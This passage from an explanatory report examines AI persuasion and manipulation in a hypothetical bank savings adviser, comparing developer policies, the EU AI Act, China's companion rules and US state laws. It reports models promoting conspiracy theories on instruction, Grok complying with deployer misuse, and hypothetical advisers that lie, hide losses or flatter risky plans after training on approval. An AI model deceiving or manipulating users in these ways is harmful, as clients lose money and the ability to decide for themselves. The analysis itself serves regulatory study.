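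The experiments on political opinion partly support this decision, because most of the change they measured faded within months. But they also show that researchers can measure persuasion. And a client who has bought an unsuitable fund may not be able to undo the purchase cheaply. Limits on campaigning would not apply to a savings adviser, and investigators looking for covert propaganda would have no reason to examine one. That leaves the rules for model behaviour, under which OpenAI's models should not steer users in pursuit of an agenda of their own.

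Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader social and regulatory issue. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* is more critical, noting that persuasion is no longer even a "Research Category", OpenAI's label for risks that need further study but do not meet the tests for tracking. Later in 2025, however, OpenAI signed a European code that requires developers to assess harmful manipulation.

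Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also has no threshold for persuasion. In the October 2024 version, Anthropic acknowledged the risk from highly persuasive models but said the ability was not yet understood well enough for a commitment.

Anthropic's rules for model behaviour, set out in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, are more demanding. Under the constitution, Claude should not exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass people's reasoning, and should appeal to emotion or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. The constitution also forbids creating false impressions through technically true statements or selective framing, which would cover an adviser that mentioned a portfolio's average gain but hid the loss in a bad year. Deployers can restrict what Claude helps with, but they may not turn it against its users.

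A model will not necessarily follow a written rule. When Costello and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.6 to promote conspiracy theories, it raised people's belief in them, so a bank cannot assume that Claude would refuse a manipulative instruction.

xAI tests for harmful manipulation, but only with a word game. In the version that xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) describes, the model has 15 turns to trick another model into saying a codeword without saying the word itself. It loses if the other model guesses the codeword. Grok 4.20 won 8 per cent of games, down from 13 per cent for Grok 4, and xAI concluded that the model does not pose significant risks from advanced persuasion.

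That conclusion is hard to defend, because Grok 4 lost 87 per cent of its games yet was effective at promoting conspiracy theories in the experiments by Costello and colleagues. Tricking a small model into saying a word evidently requires different skills from persuading a person. Another result on the card matters more to a bank's clients. When a deployer's instructions encouraged misuse, Grok 4.20 complied in 32 per cent of test scenarios, compared with 16 per cent for Grok 4. xAI attributes the increase to the model being better at following instructions.

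### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans certain uses of AI, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices*, the bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and the European Commission published guidelines on them two days later. The guidelines are not binding, so courts may read the law differently.

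Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* explains that the ban on manipulation in Article 5(1)(a) has several elements, all of which must be present for the ban to apply.

To be prohibited, a system must use a subliminal technique, which works below the level of awareness, or a "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" one. The technique must have the objective or effect of materially distorting a person's behaviour, which means impairing their ability to make an informed decision so that they make one they would not otherwise have made. That decision must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to do so. The guidelines include financial harm, and they consider how severe and reversible the harm is and how many people it affects.

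Suppose the bank offers its adviser in the EU, and the adviser falsely tells the cautious client with £50,000 that the share fund has never had a losing year. She invests £40,000 in it instead of the £10,000 she should have in shares. The claim is deceptive and changes her decision. If shares fall by 30 per cent, she could lose £11,800, almost a quarter of her savings and a loss that a regulator could reasonably call significant. If the same lie had led her to invest £12,500, the extra risk would be equivalent to losing only £12.50 a year, and the ban probably would not apply.

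In another version, the adviser recommends £25,000 in shares and truthfully states the average gain, but leaves out the loss in a bad year. A regulator would have to show that this omission is a deceptive technique rather than ordinary salesmanship. If the bank had instructed the adviser to hide losses, that would be strong evidence. Proving significant harm would be harder, since the portfolio costs her the equivalent of £450 a year.

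Other EU laws deal with this selective pitch more directly, without requiring proof of significant harm. Consumer law bans misleading omissions, and investment law requires firms to give clients fair and clear information and to check that personal recommendations suit them.

The unintended slant is the hardest to classify. Suppose nobody told the adviser to favour shares, but training on clients' approval taught it to praise risky plans. Although the word "purposefully" seems to exclude this case, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* says that the ban applies even when nobody intends to manipulate, and the law covers a technique's effect as well as its objective. According to the Commission's guidelines, a model can also learn manipulative techniques when training on human feedback rewards them. A regulator could therefore argue that the adviser's flattery is a learned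 technique. That argument would fail if the slant came only from badly chosen questions about the client's plans, because the adviser would have made a mistake without using any technique on her.

### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

Article 5 of the AI Act applies to AI systems and how people use them. The Act also sets duties for developers of general-purpose models. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives these developers one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

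That chapter applies to the most capable models and lists four risks that developers must always assess: harmful manipulation, cyber attacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One developer's safety framework, collected by METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI models, uses the same four categories. The Code describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions.

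Developers must test for this risk, decide in advance how much of it they will accept, and report their assessment to the EU's AI Office, which can scrutinize the level they chose. The Code could therefore lead a developer to find out how persuasive its model is, but it would not apply to a bank that put a sales goal into the model's instructions.

### China and the US states

China's rules are more specific about emotional pressure. Five government agencies published the measures in April 2026 (Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, 2026), and they took effect on 15 July (Economic Information Daily, *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect*, 2026).

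Providers may not use emotional manipulation to push users into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests, or flatter users excessively and make them dependent. When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly without prolonging the conversation, which would rule out many of the replies De Freitas and colleagues found in companion apps. Users must know that they are talking to an AI, and those who show signs of dependence must receive a reminder after every two hours of continuous use. If a provider detects a threat to a user's life or a risk of major financial loss, it must intervene and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact.

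However, the measures apply only to services that imitate a human personality to provide continuing emotional interaction. They exclude customer service, question answering and work assistants, so they would not cover an ordinary savings adviser, though they might cover one that presented itself as a caring friend and chatted with the client every evening. The fines are also small. Latham & Watkins put the maximum at 200,000 yuan, or about $30,000, for violations that endanger life and health and lead to harm, though authorities can also order a provider to stop offering the service.

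The main US state laws on companion chatbots are New York's, which took effect in November 2025, and California's, which took effect in January 2026. Both require operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to disclose that the companion is an AI. New York requires this disclosure at the start and at least every three hours. California requires it when a reasonable person might think they were talking to a human, and requires reminders every three hours for users known to be children. California also lets users harmed by a violation sue the operator. Both laws exclude chatbots that only provide customer service.

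State disclosure laws apply more widely. Since 2019, California has banned the use of bots that hide their artificial identity to mislead people into buying something or to influence their votes. A 2025 Maine law requires businesses to disclose a chatbot if consumers might otherwise take it for a person. Utah's law is the most relevant to the savings adviser, because it requires people in licensed occupations to disclose their use of AI in high-risk conversations. Since a 2025 amendment, these can include personalised financial advice.

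These laws require a company to disclose that the adviser is an AI, which the bank's client already knows, but not that it has a sales goal. Yet experiments suggest that disclosing a model's aim reduces political persuasion far more than an AI label does. General laws against deceptive business practices still apply to false claims and some omissions.

### Three firms and one adviser

Suppose the bank buys its language model from one company and its optimiser from another. A client who ends up with too much money in shares sees only the bank's name, even though each possible cause lies with a different firm.

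| Cause of the slant | Firm that can remove it | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to favour the share fund | The bank | The instructions |
| A commission in the optimiser's formula | The bank or the optimiser's supplier, depending on who controls the formula | The formula and the sales contract |
| Training on clients' approval | The model's developer, or the bank if it retrained the model | Training records and ratings |
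| Poor questions or badly recorded answers | The bank, or the firm that designed the interview | Clients' records, compared with independent interviews |

The AI Act distinguishes the "provider", which develops a system or has it developed and offers it under its own name, from the "deployer", which uses it. A bank that combines the two products into an adviser under its own brand would normally be both. Article 5 covers selling a banned system, putting it into service and using it, so the bank could not avoid liability because others had built the parts. The model's developer must tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do. The Act also requires suppliers of parts for "high-risk" systems to share technical information, but investment advice, unlike credit scoring, is not on its list of high-risk uses. The bank would therefore need a contract that gives it access to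 the optimiser's formula.

Under EU investment law, similarly, a firm that outsources an important function remains fully responsible for it. The Canadian case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) supports the same principle for chatbots. The airline's chatbot had wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to compensate the customer.

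Making the bank responsible gives the client one firm to complain to, and the bank can choose its suppliers and test the whole system. But it can't inspect a commercial model's training, and a small bank may have little power to demand changes. A fair arrangement would let the bank compensate the client and then recover the cost from whichever supplier caused the fault. This requires someone to keep the optimiser's output, the recorded γ and the instructions in force on the day. Without those records, the three firms can blame one another and no one can settle the matter.

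### Rules on outcomes and rules on technique

Legislators could prohibit certain techniques or penalise bad results. Article 5 bans a practice only if it uses such a technique and is likely to cause significant harm. This protects ordinary advertising, but the ban does not cover manipulation that does no significant harm, or unsuitable sales made without a technique that a regulator can identify.

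The evidence on hidden aims favours rules on outcomes, since an adviser can mislead people without using recognisable techniques and may learn new tactics when old ones are penalised. A rule requiring recommendations to suit clients would cover tactics that nobody had thought to ban.

However, regulators could easily measure the wrong outcome. When the adviser records a cautious client as bolder than she is, her average gain goes up, so a regulator who looked only at profits would conclude that the error had helped her. Under the rule, regulators would have to measure how well each portfolio suited its owner and add up small losses across clients. A loss equivalent to £450 a year may not be significant harm to one client, but the same error would cost 10,000 such clients the equivalent of £4.5 million a year in total.

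Rules against manipulative techniques let a regulator act before anyone loses money. They also protect the client's ability to make up her own mind, which matters even when she loses no money. They work best for conduct that an honest adviser never needs, such as false claims, invented deadlines and obstructing a user who wants to leave. But they work badly for broad categories like appeals to fear, because an honest warning about losses might count as one, and AI judges are too unreliable to decide whether a single conversation was manipulative.

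A regulator could ban that short list of techniques and check everything else by its results. Independent advisers could interview a random sample of buyers and judge whether the fund suited each of them. Under the sales-maximising policy described earlier, the fund is unsuitable for half of all buyers. If it is unsuitable for only one in ten of an honest adviser's buyers, a sample of 100 would easily be enough to distinguish the two. The check would miss a slight bias towards shares, but that would cost each client very little.
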